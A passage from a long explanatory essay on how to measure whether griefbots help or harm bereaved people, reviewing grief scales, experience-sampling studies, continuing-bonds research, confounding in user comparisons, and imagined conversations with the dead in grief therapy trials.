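But she still has the symptoms that the DSM-5-TR diagnosis requires. Researchers usually count a symptom as present if the person rates it 4 or 5. At the start Maureen had yearning and three of the eight further symptoms: emotional pain, difficulty getting back into life, and loneliness. Three months later she has the same symptoms, except that disbelief has replaced loneliness. Some mismatch between the cut-off of 30 and the DSM symptom rule is expected. When Prigerson and colleagues compared the two, the agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.70 and 0.89.

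Two points is also a very small change. *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (Franzen and Lenferink, 2025) reports on a trial with 184 Dutch adults who had lost someone three to six months earlier. The researchers interviewed them by telephone and scored ten grief symptoms, also on a scale from 10 to 50. About half spent the first two weeks on a waiting list and received nothing from the researchers except the interviews. Over those two weeks, the waiting group's average fell from 29.7 to 27.4, and the share above this measure's cut-off of 33 fell from 37% to 27%. Maureen is further from the death, so her grief would probably ease more slowly by itself, but she had three months rather than two weeks.

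Franzen and Lenferink used the reliable change index to decide whether an individual had really changed. The index compares the change in a person's score with the error in the measurement. The usual formula for that error is the standard deviation of the starting scores multiplied by the square root of 2 × (1 − reliability). With their standard deviation of 7.29 and reliability of 0.818, the error is about 4.4 points. A change has to be at least 1.96 times the error to count, so a person's score had to move by about nine points. Even with the best reliability found for the PG-13-R, 0.93, and the same standard deviation, the threshold would be over five points. By this test, Maureen has neither improved nor deteriorated.

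Her total score doesn't show whether the griefbot helped her. If her answers are accurate, she is much less lonely and in a little less pain, which is a real benefit. She also finds it harder to believe that Colin is dead, which could mean a slower recovery according to O'Connor's theory of grief as learning.

The change in disbelief could also be noise. A single answer is generally less reliable than the sum of ten answers, and a one-point increase in one widow is very weak evidence of a real change.

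In a study of 200 widows, much of this noise would cancel out. If their average disbelief rose by one point while their average loneliness fell by two, anyone who saw only the total scores would miss an important finding. Total scores work well when symptoms rise and fall together, as they mostly do when researchers compare one mourner with another. A griefbot might break that pattern by giving a lonely person something to talk to while making the death feel less real. Griefbot studies should therefore report every item, as well as how many people got reliably worse. The PhenX Toolkit, a library of standard measures for researchers, already encourages users of the PG-13-R to examine individual items.

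If disbelief is the main worry, a single item is a weak measure of it. *Testing the cognitive-behavioral model of prolonged grief disorder (PGD)* used a separate five-item scale of how unreal the death feels. Other symptoms have longer scales too, including a 21-item scale for yearning and a 15-item scale for avoidance.

### What Maureen does with the rest of her week

A symptom score doesn't measure how Maureen divides her time between the loss and rebuilding her life, the two sides of the dual process model. Michael Caserta and Dale Lund designed the Inventory of Daily Widowed Life (2007) to measure this. Widowed people rate, from 1 to 4, how much time they spent on each of 22 activities in the past week. Half of the activities are loss-oriented, such as looking at old photographs, and half are restoration-oriented, such as learning to do new things. Subtracting the loss total from the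 restoration total gives a balance between −33 and 33, where zero means the person gave both equal time.

The balance score is easy to misread because a widow who spent the week in bed and did almost nothing on either list would score about zero, and so would a widow who did a great deal of both. A weekly total also doesn't show whether someone moved back and forth between the two, which is what the model is about. Researchers should publish both halves of the score, and preferably collect them daily.

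Griefbot use is also hard to sort into the two halves. Talking to the simulated Colin about their honeymoon is clearly loss-oriented, but Maureen may ask him how to bleed the radiators and then do it. The researchers would have to ask her what the chats were about, or get her permission to read them.

Daily functioning also needs its own measure. The PG-13-R has only one item on impairment, which does not count towards the total, so Maureen could stop going to work without her score changing. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale takes about a minute and has five questions, on work, running the home, leisure with others, leisure alone, and close relationships.

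The simplest way to measure her contact with other people is to ask how often she saw or phoned someone this week and compare the answer with the week before she began using the griefbot. A two-point drop in loneliness would be good news if she were seeing her sister as often as before, but if she had stopped, it would look more like one of the harms Lindemann had in mind.

The company's logs would record when and for how long Maureen used the bot more accurately than she could remember. But using it for forty minutes a night doesn't by itself mean she is dependent on it. The logs can't show whether she finds it hard to limit her use. Trials of companion chatbots have used questionnaires to measure this.

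### Asking five times a day

If Maureen filled in the PG-13-R straight after a good conversation with the bot, she might well report a better month than she would have that morning. Researchers can separate an hour's relief from a lasting change by using experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to answer a few questions about the last few hours.

Franzen and Lenferink sent their participants five prompts a day for 14 days. Each time, participants used a scale of 0 to 6 to rate 11 grief reactions over the past three hours, such as "I found myself yearning for him/her". They also recorded where they were, who they were with and how pleasant the company was. Each prompt took a minute or two to answer, and participants answered about two thirds of them on average.

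The trial's main purpose was to test whether asking someone about their dead husband 70 times in a fortnight affects their grief. It found no significant difference in grief, post-traumatic stress or depression between the people who answered the prompts and those who waited. In each group about 3% got reliably worse. In earlier studies without a waiting group, grief fell during the sampling period, which raised the possibility that self-monitoring helps. But in this trial grief also fell among the people who were waiting, which is a good reason to doubt that explanation. Without a comparison group, researchers studying griefbots could make the same mistake and credit the bot with a fall in grief that would have happened anyway.

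Suppose Maureen's yearning is 5 at six o'clock and falls to 2 by half past nine, after she talks to the bot at eight. If it is back at 5 the next afternoon, and her average is the same in the third month as in the first, the bot gives her relief for the evening but has not changed her grief. If her average has dropped to 3, including on days when she didn't use the bot, her grief has eased, although showing why would require a comparison with similar people who don't use one. If her yearning now reaches 6 on evenings when she can't use the bot, which it never did before, that would suggest she has come to rely on it. The PG-13-R might give the same total in the first and third cases.

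Studies of daily grief have so far been small, and *Daily life after the death of a loved one* (Ergun, Topal and colleagues, 2026) found only 18. Fourteen used a daily diary, and four prompted participants several times a day. None was about griefbots, and none met the reviewers' standard for good reporting. But their findings point to several ways a griefbot study could go wrong.

Grief scores can depend on whether people report their feelings as they occur or from memory. In a Dutch study covered by the review, people rated their yearning, preoccupation, disbelief and loneliness lower during the day than when they looked back in an interview. If a company asked new customers how much they had yearned over the past month, and later asked them right after a chat how much they were yearning at that moment, it would probably see an improvement even if its bot had no effect. The questions before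 and after have to cover the same length of time.

Grief also goes up and down whether or not someone uses a griefbot. Lenferink, Terback and colleagues (2024) followed 38 people in *Fluctuations of prolonged grief disorder reactions in the daily life* and found that those with more severe grief overall also had larger swings from one survey prompt to the next (the correlations for the 11 reactions ran from 0.37 to 0.68). People who open the bot when their yearning is at its worst will often yearn less an hour later whatever they do. The most severely affected users would then seem to get the most relief. A fairer test would compare Maureen's evenings with the bot to evenings when she yearned just as much at six o'clock and did something else.

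Grief also varies with company. In *An experience sampling study exploring associations between contextual factors and prolonged grief* (Pociūnaitė, Kraiss and colleagues, 2025), the loss felt more unreal to 53 bereaved people, and they were more preoccupied with it, when they were alone than in pleasant company. *The association between one's social life and symptoms of prolonged grief* (Specker, Pociūnaitė-Ott and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 people bereaved by homicide, suicide or accident. They grieved less at times when they enjoyed other people's company more than usual, but those with more pleasant social lives than other participants did not grieve less overall. This is why it helps to compare each person with herself at different times.

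Most people presumably talk to a griefbot when they are alone, so Colin's death might feel less real to Maureen around the time of her chats simply because nobody else is in the house. She would need to report who she was with at each survey prompt so that researchers could compare her evenings alone, with and without the bot.

Daily data also strengthen the case for looking at individual symptoms. Pociūnaitė-Ott, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic networks of prolonged grief symptoms in daily life*, followed 229 people and found that yearning, preoccupation and sadness tended to occur together at a given moment. Loneliness went with numbness, meaninglessness and difficulty getting back into life. A bot could plausibly affect one group of symptoms without affecting the other.

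Some of the same researchers have proposed a daily scale with just two items, yearning and sadness, to make it less tiresome to answer. That seems sensible for most purposes, but a griefbot study should add back disbelief, the symptom with the most specific prediction about it. *A FAIR intensive longitudinal data archive on prolonged grief in daily life* describes open data on 315 people, which researchers could also use to estimate roughly how grief varies from hour to hour without a griefbot.

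### When the bot changes the answer and not the grief

In its guide for clinicians, the software company Blueprint words the PG-13-R item on disbelief as "do you have trouble believing that the person who died is really gone?" Before Maureen had the bot, this question could have only one meaning for her. Now she might answer 4 for either of two reasons. She might half expect Colin to walk through the door, which is a symptom of grief. Or she might know that he is dead, and have closed his bank account, but have decided that something of him survives in the messages, which is closer to an opinion about the technology.

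Items on preoccupation and avoidance have similar problems. Someone who talks to a simulation of her husband for forty minutes a night is thinking about him for at least that long, so her preoccupation score may rise just because she uses the bot. Her avoidance score may be misleadingly low. She encounters his words and perhaps his voice every day, so she may truthfully answer that she doesn't avoid reminders of him. But if the bot talks as though he were alive, asking what's for dinner, she could be using it to avoid the fact that he is dead.

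The Inventory of Complicated Grief is worse in this respect because two of its items measure how often the mourner hears the dead person's voice or sees them standing there. When the inventory was published in 1995, reporting either experience meant something like a hallucination. A user of a video griefbot could answer "often" to both items because they see and hear the dead person in the app.

These distortions could make griefbots look better or worse than they are, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Prigerson and colleagues published their validation in February 2021, five months after Joshua Barbeau first opened Project December, so griefbot users cannot have made up much of their samples. No one appears to have validated any of these scales in griefbot users since. High reliability in the older samples doesn't rule out these distortions, because griefbot users could all misread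 the disbelief item in the same way and still give very consistent answers.

Researchers can look for this problem with cognitive interviews, in which a person answers each item aloud and explains what they took it to mean. The Dutch researchers used such interviews with experts when they wrote their 11 daily items, and twenty or thirty with griefbot users would probably show which PG-13-R items need rewording. With several hundred users and non-users, a statistical test could then show whether people with the same overall severity of grief answer the disbelief item differently depending on whether they have a bot. Until then, a study could ask anyone who reports disbelief a follow-up question, such as whether they ever forget, even briefly, that the person has died. Researchers would learn more from Maureen's answer than from the change in her total score.

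## Whether keeping a bond with the dead predicts worse grief

Griefbots are new, but since the 1990s psychologists have measured older ways of staying close to the dead, such as photographs, letters and imagined advice. If people who keep strong bonds of this kind go on to grieve for longer, that would be some reason to worry about Maureen's evenings with the simulated Colin.

### The Continuing Bonds Scale

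The most common measure is the Continuing Bonds Scale, which began as four interview questions in 1999. *Continuing bonds, risk factors for complicated grief, and adjustment to bereavement* (Field and Filanosky, 2010) introduced the current 16-item version. For each item, people rate how often they had a particular experience in the past month.

Ten items measure internalised bonds, in which the mourner draws on the dead person as an inner guide or comfort. For example, people rate how often they thought about the ways the dead person had changed them for the better. The other six measure externalised bonds, in which the mourner senses the dead person or treats them as physically present. One of these reads, "I imagined that the deceased might suddenly appear as though still alive." Maureen would score on the first set if she asked herself what Colin would have done about the boiler, and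 on the second if she kept mistaking strangers at the bus stop for him.

Field and Filanosky expected internalised bonds to be healthy and externalised bonds to show that the person hadn't taken in the death. They gave the scale to 502 bereaved people online. As they predicted, people scored higher on externalised bonds if the death had been violent or they felt responsible for it. Those people also had weaker internalised bonds. Stronger internalised bonds were associated with more personal growth since the loss.

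The division was much less clear in Germany. In *Still With Me?*, Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) gave 364 mourners a translated scale and the Inventory of Complicated Grief. Among the women, who made up 90% of the sample, the correlation with grief was 0.35 for externalised bonds and 0.32 for internalised ones. Both kinds were also associated with slightly more personal growth. Violent death was again associated with externalised bonds alone, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in them.

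Other samples fit the theory better. *Internalized and externalized continuing bonds in bereaved parents* (Scholtes and Browne, 2015) surveyed 354 parents from online support groups. Parents with stronger internalised bonds were coping better with their grief, while those with stronger externalised bonds were coping worse. *Attachment insecurities, continuing bonds, and grief among family caregivers* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 66 people in Taiwan who had cared for a relative with terminal cancer. The correlation with grief was 0.39 for externalised bonds and a non-significant 0.20 for internalised ones. With 66 people, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

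Externalised bonds are fairly consistently associated with worse grief, while internalised bonds aren't consistently associated with any outcome. *The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement* (Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023), the largest recent review, reached a similar conclusion from 79 studies of about 13,366 people. It summarised the studies in words because they were too different to average. There appears to be no meta-analysis of bonds and grief, and therefore no pooled correlation.

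Hewson and colleagues also found that bonds comfort most people and distress a minority. Eisma and Nguyen (2022), in *How we continue bonds with deceased persons*, think the evidence on balance ties bonds to poorer adjustment. They could both be right. A widow may get out the photographs because she is having a terrible week, and find that they help. She would describe that comfort in an interview, but her survey answers would add to the correlation between bonds and severe grief. The type of study therefore matters a lot. Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen (2022), in *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide*, found mostly positive experiences, but 13 of the 15 studies they reviewed were qualitative and the two quantitative ones were of poor quality.

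### Do bonds come before grief, or after it?

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether keeping a bond with the dead makes grief worse or severe grief makes people seek that bond. Few studies have done this, and most of those had small samples.

*Continuing bonds and adjustment at 5 years after the death of a spouse* (Field, Gal-Oz and Bonanno, 2003) measured grief four times in 39 widowed people. Those with the strongest bonds at five years had grieved more intensely throughout. But the study measured bonds only at five years, so the people who grieved hardest at six months may have been the ones who kept the strongest bonds.

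In *Continuing bonds and grief*, Boelen, Stroebe and colleagues (2006) measured bonds before later grief, as a test of prediction requires. They assessed bonds in 56 people 7 to 12 months after the death, and grief nine months later, controlling for how severe it had been at the start. Some bonds did predict later grief, but accounts of the study disagree about which ones. The abstract gives memories as the strong predictor and the dead person's possessions as a weak one, whereas Eisma and Nguyen name possessions as the predictor of worse grief. With 56 people, neither version is a safe basis for advice about what to do with the dead person's possessions.

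The most informative study is *From loss to disorder* (2024), which examined proximity seeking, meaning deliberate efforts to feel close to the dead person. One example, from a questionnaire described in *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement*, is "I am still carrying out a routine as a way of caring for them." In *From loss to disorder*, people who sought more closeness had more symptoms of prolonged grief later, and people who had more symptoms sought more closeness later. Both effects appeared over the shorter and the longer follow-up. The paper describes this as a vicious cycle, in which people seek closeness to manage their pain and the closeness keeps the pain going.

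That is the best available answer on direction, but it doesn't prove cause. Someone who had an unusually close marriage might both seek more closeness and grieve more at every assessment, without one causing the other. There is also some evidence that bonds don't slow recovery. Hewson and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw, heard or sensed the dead had higher levels of prolonged grief at six months than people who didn't, but distress fell similarly in both groups up to 18 months.

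### How a griefbot that does nothing could look harmful

If severe grief makes people seek closeness to the dead, it will probably also make them try griefbots. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mourners have severe grief and 60% of them use a griefbot. The other 800 have mild grief, and 15% of them use one. Later, 50% of the severe group and 5% of the mild group have prolonged grief disorder (PGD), and within each group the rate is the same for users and non-users.

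| | Griefbot users | Later have PGD | Non-users | Later have PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grief at the start | 120 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Mild grief at the start | 120 | 6 | 680 | 34 |
| **Everyone** | **240** | **66 (27.5%)** | **760** | **74 (9.7%)** |

PGD is almost three times as common among users, even though the bot had no effect on anyone, because half of the users had severe grief to begin with, compared with about a tenth of the non-users. This confounding by severity could even make a helpful bot look harmful. If the bot cut the rate of PGD among its severely grieving users from 50% to 40%, the overall rate among users would still be 22.5%, more than twice the rate among non-users.

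Comparing users and non-users who began with the same severity of grief makes the rates in the table identical, but only if researchers know who has severe grief. Suppose their questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong group. Among the people it labels severe, 41% of users and 19% of non-users would later have PGD. Among those it labels mild, the figures would be 14% and 6%. Researchers could truthfully report that they had adjusted for initial grief and still find that users were more than twice as likely to have PGD, even though the bot had no effect.

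This happens because most non-users labelled severe are mild cases misclassified by the questionnaire, while most users labelled severe are classified correctly. Boelen and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment in their study of ordinary bonds, so measurement error could also account for some of their result.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the correlation between bonds and grief arises because the scales used to measure them overlap. The Inventory of Complicated Grief includes items on hearing and seeing the dead person, as does the externalised part of the Continuing Bonds Scale. Hopf and colleagues used both scales, so a widow who heard her husband's voice would have scored higher on each.

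Eisma and Nguyen tried to avoid this overlap. They wrote a six-item scale of visible behaviour, such as looking at photographs, visiting the grave or talking about the person with family, and gave it to 694 bereaved adults. They also dropped two yearning items from their measure of prolonged grief. After adjusting for age, education, time since the death and its cause, they found that this behaviour explained a further 7% of the variation in grief. Overlap therefore doesn't fully explain the link between bonds and grief, but the remaining link is modest.

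The time since the death also matters. Eisma and Nguyen mention a study that asked widows about their bonds and moods in daily life. Bonds were associated only with bad moods four months after the death, but with both good and bad moods after two years. Mood also worsened after bond behaviour in the recent widows, but not in the others. A griefbot study might therefore find harm in recent widows and none in those widowed for two years, even if both groups used the same bot in the same way.

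Whether a strong bond is a problem may depend on how the person died. *Continuing bonds in adjustment to bereavement* (Stroebe, Abakoumkin and colleagues, 2012) followed 60 widowed people for two years. Those with strong bonds after an unexpected death did worst throughout. Those with strong bonds after an expected death suffered at first but improved. People with weaker bonds had fewer symptoms, whether or not they had expected the death. Colin died of a heart attack, so Maureen would belong to the group that did worst, though each group was small.

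The results on attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to people they are close to, are among the most confusing. In theory, insecurely attached people should form more externalised bonds, but neither the German nor the Taiwanese researchers found this. Currier, Irish and colleagues (2015), in *Attachment, continuing bonds, and complicated grief following violent loss*, found that bonds predicted severe grief best in people who keep others at a distance and worry little about being abandoned, and less well in people who worry a lot and don't keep their distance.

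This complicates Neimeyer's warning about anxious griefbot users. He may be right that they would use griefbots most, but the link between bonds with the dead and worse grief seems weaker for them, at least after a violent death. Distant people may need watching too. In the systematic review *The Relationship Between Adult Attachment and Complicated Grief*, a distant attachment style predicted later grief in all five studies that followed people over time.

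Culture and religion affect what a bond with the dead means to a mourner. Hewson and colleagues found that sensing the dead often comforted people who understood it in spiritual terms, for instance as proof that the dead person was at peace. But one person bereaved by suicide thought the dead woman might be "stuck in limbo and unhappy", which is close to what frightened Christi Angel about her chat. Many people kept such experiences to themselves because they expected others to think them crazy. In Japan, where keeping a connection with the dead can be an ordinary part of life, mourners might feel less need to hide them. But most participants in this research have been white Christian women, so the evidence can't show whether bonds are safer in cultures that expect them.

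### Reminiscence, rumination and avoidance

A single score for bonds also lumps together different ways of thinking about the dead. In *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling* (2025), Lee, Prigerson and colleagues asked bereaved adults in New York State to write for at least 20 minutes a day for a week. Some of the website's 44 prompts invited people to address the dead person directly. Among the 96 who finished, the average PG-13-R score fell from 24.9 to 21.2 after a week and 19.8 after a month.

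There was no comparison group, and 41 people dropped out, so the fall doesn't show that writing helped. People who wrote more about the dead person's faults had milder grief at all three assessments, and those who wrote more about guilt and regret improved more between the first week and the end of the month. But the researchers tested about 60 correlations and found six that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three.

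If the result about faults holds up, it matters for griefbots, because an agreeable simulation gives people little reason to remember what was difficult about the person who died. Users can raise difficult subjects themselves, as the Scientific American reporter did when he asked his simulated father about being selfish.

Rumination means repeatedly going over the causes and consequences of a death, such as wondering every night whether an earlier ambulance would have saved the person. Some psychologists think it is a way to avoid facing the fact that the person is dead, even though it keeps the death in mind. In *From loss to disorder*, people who ruminated more about the loss had more severe prolonged grief later. A griefbot would let someone ruminate in conversation as often as they wanted. Maureen could ask the simulated Colin every evening whether she should have noticed his chest pains,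 and she would get an answer every time.

People who avoid reminders of the death also tend to have worse grief. The evidence about cause is better for avoidance than for bonds, because therapies that reduce avoidance also reduce symptoms. Some of these therapies also have people cut down on things they do very often to maintain the bond, but no trial has tested that step separately.

Eisma and his colleagues think many people with prolonged grief seek out reminders of the dead person while avoiding reminders of the death. They tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*. Each of 72 people, all bereaved for at least a year, supplied two photographs of the person who had died. They looked through these and pictures of strangers and landscapes, pressing the space bar when they wanted to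 move on. They spent about nine seconds on a photograph of the dead person and two on a stranger. People with more severe grief looked at the dead person for longer (correlation 0.32). When words such as "death" or "grave" were added to the photographs, people with severe grief didn't move on any faster than others did.

This experiment supported the first half of the idea but not the second, while questionnaires have supported both. In Eisma and Lenferink (2023), *Co-occurrence of approach and avoidance in prolonged grief*, about a third of bereaved adults tended toward both approach and avoidance, and they had more severe grief than those who did less of either. A griefbot that plays a living husband would let such a person seek him out while avoiding the fact of his death.

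### Which kind of bond does a griefbot resemble?

A bond kept through a griefbot seems externalised, because the bot's words come from outside the mourner and some users treat the dead person as present. Angel, for example, looked around the room for Cameroun. If these bonds are externalised, the most consistent evidence linking bonds with the dead to worse grief applies to them.

However, the externalised items mostly record mistakes, such as taking a stranger for the dead person. Psychologists worry about these mistakes because they suggest the mourner hasn't accepted the death. Joshua Barbeau, whose bot played Jessica's ghost, didn't mistake the bot for her.

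A bond with a simulation could be called internalised because users ask it for advice, comfort or forgiveness, which people with internalised bonds get from their own mental image of the dead person. A widow who hears a plausible version of her husband's advice often enough might learn to supply it herself. But Nolan lost her inner guide after she built her bot.

For most users, I would compare a griefbot to a box of old letters. Eisma and Nguyen's scale has an item about watching or listening to things that recall life with the dead person, such as photos, videos and letters. Opening a griefbot built from eight years of text messages fits that item well, because it is deliberate, usually done alone, and doesn't require a false belief. If that comparison is right, the most relevant evidence is the two-way link between proximity seeking and prolonged grief. That link is a reason for caution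 about heavy use by people who are already grieving severely, but much less reason to worry about someone who opens the app on a birthday.

But letters to the dead get no replies. *Grief, Continuing Bonds, and Unreciprocated Love* (Millar and Lopez-Cantero, 2022) points out that the dead seemingly can't take an active part in a relationship, which is a problem for philosophers who think love has to be mutual. A griefbot does appear to take part. Among the older ways of keeping a bond, visiting a medium is perhaps the closest match, and Hewson and colleagues mention research in which such contact eased people's guilt. Mediums charge by the session, though, and are hard to reach at night.

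The answer may also change while someone uses the bot. Maureen might start by treating it like a box of old letters but, after three months of using it in the evenings, half expect Colin to be upset if she goes out. A researcher could detect that change by giving her the Continuing Bonds Scale before she first opens the app and again later, with an added question about whether her answers referred to Colin himself or the simulation.

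## Imagined conversations with the dead in grief therapy

Joshua Barbeau's grief-therapy group asked him to write to Jessica, who had died. Some therapists also ask the patient to supply the dead person's reply. Researchers have run randomised trials of a treatment that includes this kind of imagined conversation, which is closer to using a griefbot than any other practice they have tested as carefully.

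### Speaking to the dead and answering for them

Katherine Shear, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, designed the treatment for complicated grief, an older name for much the same condition as prolonged grief disorder (PGD). The treatment takes 16 sessions, usually one a week. The imagined conversation comes in the last six sessions, after a lot of other work.

Patients bring a friend or relative to the third session. From the fourth, they close their eyes and spend about ten minutes telling the story of how they learned of the death, while the therapist periodically asks how distressed they are. They listen to a recording of this at home every day. They gradually return to things they have been avoiding, such as a photo album or a favourite restaurant. They answer questionnaires about the person who died, including what was annoying about them and what they don't miss. Throughout, they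 plan enjoyable activities and work towards a goal of their own.

*Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022), a set of slides from Shear's Center for Prolonged Grief at Columbia, describes an imagined conversation that lasts 10 to 15 minutes. If Maureen were the patient, the therapist would ask her to rate her distress, close her eyes and imagine being with Colin shortly after he died. She could tell him or ask him anything. She might apologise for not taking his chest pains seriously. Then she would answer as Colin. Afterwards she would rate her distress again and talk with the therapist for about 10 minutes about what the conversation was like.

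The exercise can bring up things that a patient didn't plan to say. In one published case, a woman called Grace began by apologising to her sister Jane for being out of the room when she died. She then turned to what bothered her more, which was that she had encouraged Jane to stay with an unfaithful husband. Grace thought Jane might otherwise never have caught HIV.

The empty-chair exercise is similar. The patient imagines the dead person sitting in a chair, speaks to them, and switches places to reply. In SevenPonds' *Meaning-Focused Grief Therapy*, Robert Neimeyer, who warned about anxious griefbot users, begins by asking a client how the dead man is sitting. The client replies that he is leaning back comfortably, and that the client's mother always nagged him about his posture. Neimeyer asks about the man's expression, then asks how the client would like to tell him what it feels like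 to see him smile.

The therapist sometimes supplies words too. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a session in which Neimeyer worked with a woman grieving a terminated pregnancy. When she told her daughter, "I still loved you," he offered the present tense, "I do love you," and she repeated it.

### Shear's three trials

Shear and her colleagues have tested the whole treatment in three randomised trials. The percentages below are the share of patients whom a clinician rated "much improved" or better.

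| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Improved with Shear's treatment | Improved with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 95 adults aged 18 to 85 | Interpersonal psychotherapy | 51% | 28% |
| 2014 | 151 older adults, average age 66 | Interpersonal psychotherapy | 70% | 32% |
| 2016 | 395 adults in four groups | Placebo pill with supportive visits | 82.5% | 54.8% |

Interpersonal psychotherapy is an established treatment for depression that focuses on relationships and changes of role. In the 2014 trial, it also improved grief, but Shear's treatment worked for about twice as many people, according to NEJM Journal Watch. MDedge reports that the benefit was still there six months later. According to the Center for Prolonged Grief's *Publications* page, Shear's treatment reduced depression no more than the comparison treatment did, which suggests that it acts specifically on grief.

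*Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) describes the largest trial, which also tested the antidepressant citalopram. The table compares the two groups that took a placebo pill, one with Shear's treatment and one without. The patients knew whether they were having the therapy, but the evaluators didn't. After 20 weeks, 6.7% of the therapy group had suicidal thoughts, compared with 19.0% of the other group. The therapists watched for bad reactions to the exercises and recorded no serious ones. More people than expected missed their assessments, which makes the percentages less certain. Most participants were white, well-educated women.

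In the comparison group, 54.8% of patients were much better within five months, a result as important for griefbots as the 82.5%. These patients had typically lost someone more than two years earlier, so they were mostly past the months when grief eases fastest. They were given a placebo and regularly saw a clinician, who explained grief to them, sympathised and encouraged them to take up ordinary activities again. A griefbot trial would therefore need a comparison group that got the same supportive attention.

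### What the conversation adds

None of the three trials compared the treatment with and without the imagined conversation. The conversation might be essential, or it might do nothing while the other exercises help. It could even make patients slightly worse, and the treatment would still appear effective if the other exercises helped more than the conversation harmed.

It is also hard to tell from individual cases how much imagined conversations help. *Traumatic Bereavements* describes a widow, Helen, who wrote letters to her dead husband and later played both roles in a conversation with him. Her yearning eased, but she also exercised, kept a journal and saw a therapist for another six months.

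Hatherley and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that the empty-chair exercise reduces complicated grief. Two of them, Shear's 2005 trial and a study of an integrated group therapy, tested treatments that combined the exercise with other components. The third focused on the empty chair itself but had no comparison group. Together they are weak evidence for the exercise, and even weaker evidence for a version that uses a griefbot.

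Other trials have isolated different parts of treatment. *Sleep Difficulties Are Correlated with Emotional Problems following Loss* uses data from a Dutch trial with 54 patients. One group had six sessions of cognitive restructuring, in which people examine and change unhelpful thoughts, then six of exposure, in which they face what they have been avoiding. A second group had the same sessions in the opposite order, and a third had supportive counselling. Halfway through, researchers could compare exposure alone with restructuring alone. This comparison separates the effects of two major parts of grief therapy, but it can't show what imagined conversations with the dead contribute.

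A randomised Spanish trial of internet therapy, *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*, included Shear's imaginary conversation. But both groups did the same exercises, including the conversation, in different formats, so comparing them can't isolate the conversation's effect.

Patients may also be able to recover without this kind of exercise. Rosner, Rimane and colleagues (2018), in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy*, acknowledge that recent trials of grief-focused therapy had found large effects, but they cite a small trial suggesting that behavioural activation, which helps people return to rewarding activities, might be enough. They therefore designed a trial to compare grief-focused cognitive therapy with present-centred therapy, which deals with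 patients' current problems.

*Feasibility of Present-Centered Therapy for Prolonged Grief Disorder* describes a pilot study of 20 patients who received a therapy that doesn't use imagined conversations with the dead. Afterwards, 75% no longer met the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, but the patients' average score on the Inventory of Complicated Grief stayed close to the clinical cut-off. The study had no control group. Its results suggest that when people improve a lot after an imagined conversation, the improvement is weak evidence that the conversation caused it, though they don't show that such conversations are unnecessary.

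### Two sessions and a sense of the dead

Shear's patients deliberately compose the dead person's replies, whereas patients in Induced After-Death Communication therapy (IADC) wait for an experience to come by itself. The therapist asks them to concentrate on the saddest part of the loss while making guided eye movements or feeling taps. Once the sadness has eased, they close their eyes, and many then see, hear or feel the dead person.

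Adelaide University's announcement *Breakthrough study reveals promising therapy for prolonged grief* (February 2026) gives results for 43 bereaved adults who had two 90-minute therapy sessions. During the therapy, 79% sensed the dead person in some way. Two thirds of those who started above the cut-off for prolonged grief disorder were below it at follow-up. People who had sensed the dead person felt that person's continuing presence more strongly a month later. The idea of that presence was associated with sadness before the therapy but not afterwards. If that result holds up, the link between bonds with the dead and grief can change within weeks.

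But the study had no separate control group. According to ISRCTN's *Understanding how effective 'induced after-death communication' therapy is* (2025), an entry in a trial registry, everyone waited for a month, answered the questionnaires again and then had the therapy. The waiting month gives some idea of how fast people were already improving, but it can't show whether they got better because of the contact with the dead, the eye movements, three hours with an attentive therapist, or the expectation that something remarkable would happen. Some may also have given more positive answers out of gratitude to the psychologist who had just treated them. The last questionnaire came only a month after the therapy, so a temporary improvement could look like recovery.

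The researchers registered the study in March 2025, after they finished collecting the data, so we can't use the registry entry to confirm that they picked their main outcomes before seeing the results.

In an earlier experiment with 41 bereaved adults in 2019, Holden and colleagues found that those who had induced after-death communication (IADC) therapy improved more than those who had traditional grief counselling. Researchers in Italy compared 42 people who had IADC with 43 who had talking therapy combined with another eye-movement treatment. The IADC group had milder grief straight afterwards, but after six months the difference was no longer statistically significant. The Italian researchers did not assign people to treatments at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

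A trial of a related treatment makes it harder to attribute the benefits of IADC to the sense of contact with the dead. Buck, Cairns and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned in a Community-Based, Randomized Controlled Trial*, tested Accelerated Resolution Therapy in 54 caregivers aged 60 or over. Scores on the Inventory of Complicated Grief fell by 22.8 points with four sessions of therapy and by 4.3 points on a waiting list. Buck, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Two Case Studies*, explain that patients relive the grief while making eye movements, which may make the memory less vivid and less painful. Sensing the dead is not a stated aim of the therapy. IADC might work in the same way, with the sense of presence as a welcome extra.

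In the Italian study, therapists rated how convinced 17 of the IADC patients were that their experience was objectively real. The average was 8.6 out of 10, yet the group's grief eased. A person can believe that a dead husband has made contact and still accept that he is dead. So a griefbot user who thinks something of Colin survives in the messages may be at less risk of harm than one who forgets for an hour each evening that he died.

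### Giving the empty chair a voice

Hatherley and colleagues propose that therapists could let a griefbot answer in the empty-chair exercise. A patient might first write a letter to the dead person, then do the ordinary exercise, and only then talk to a simulation, so that the person seems more present at each step. Or the patient might use the griefbot early in grief and gradually stop, which the paper calls a "soft goodbye".

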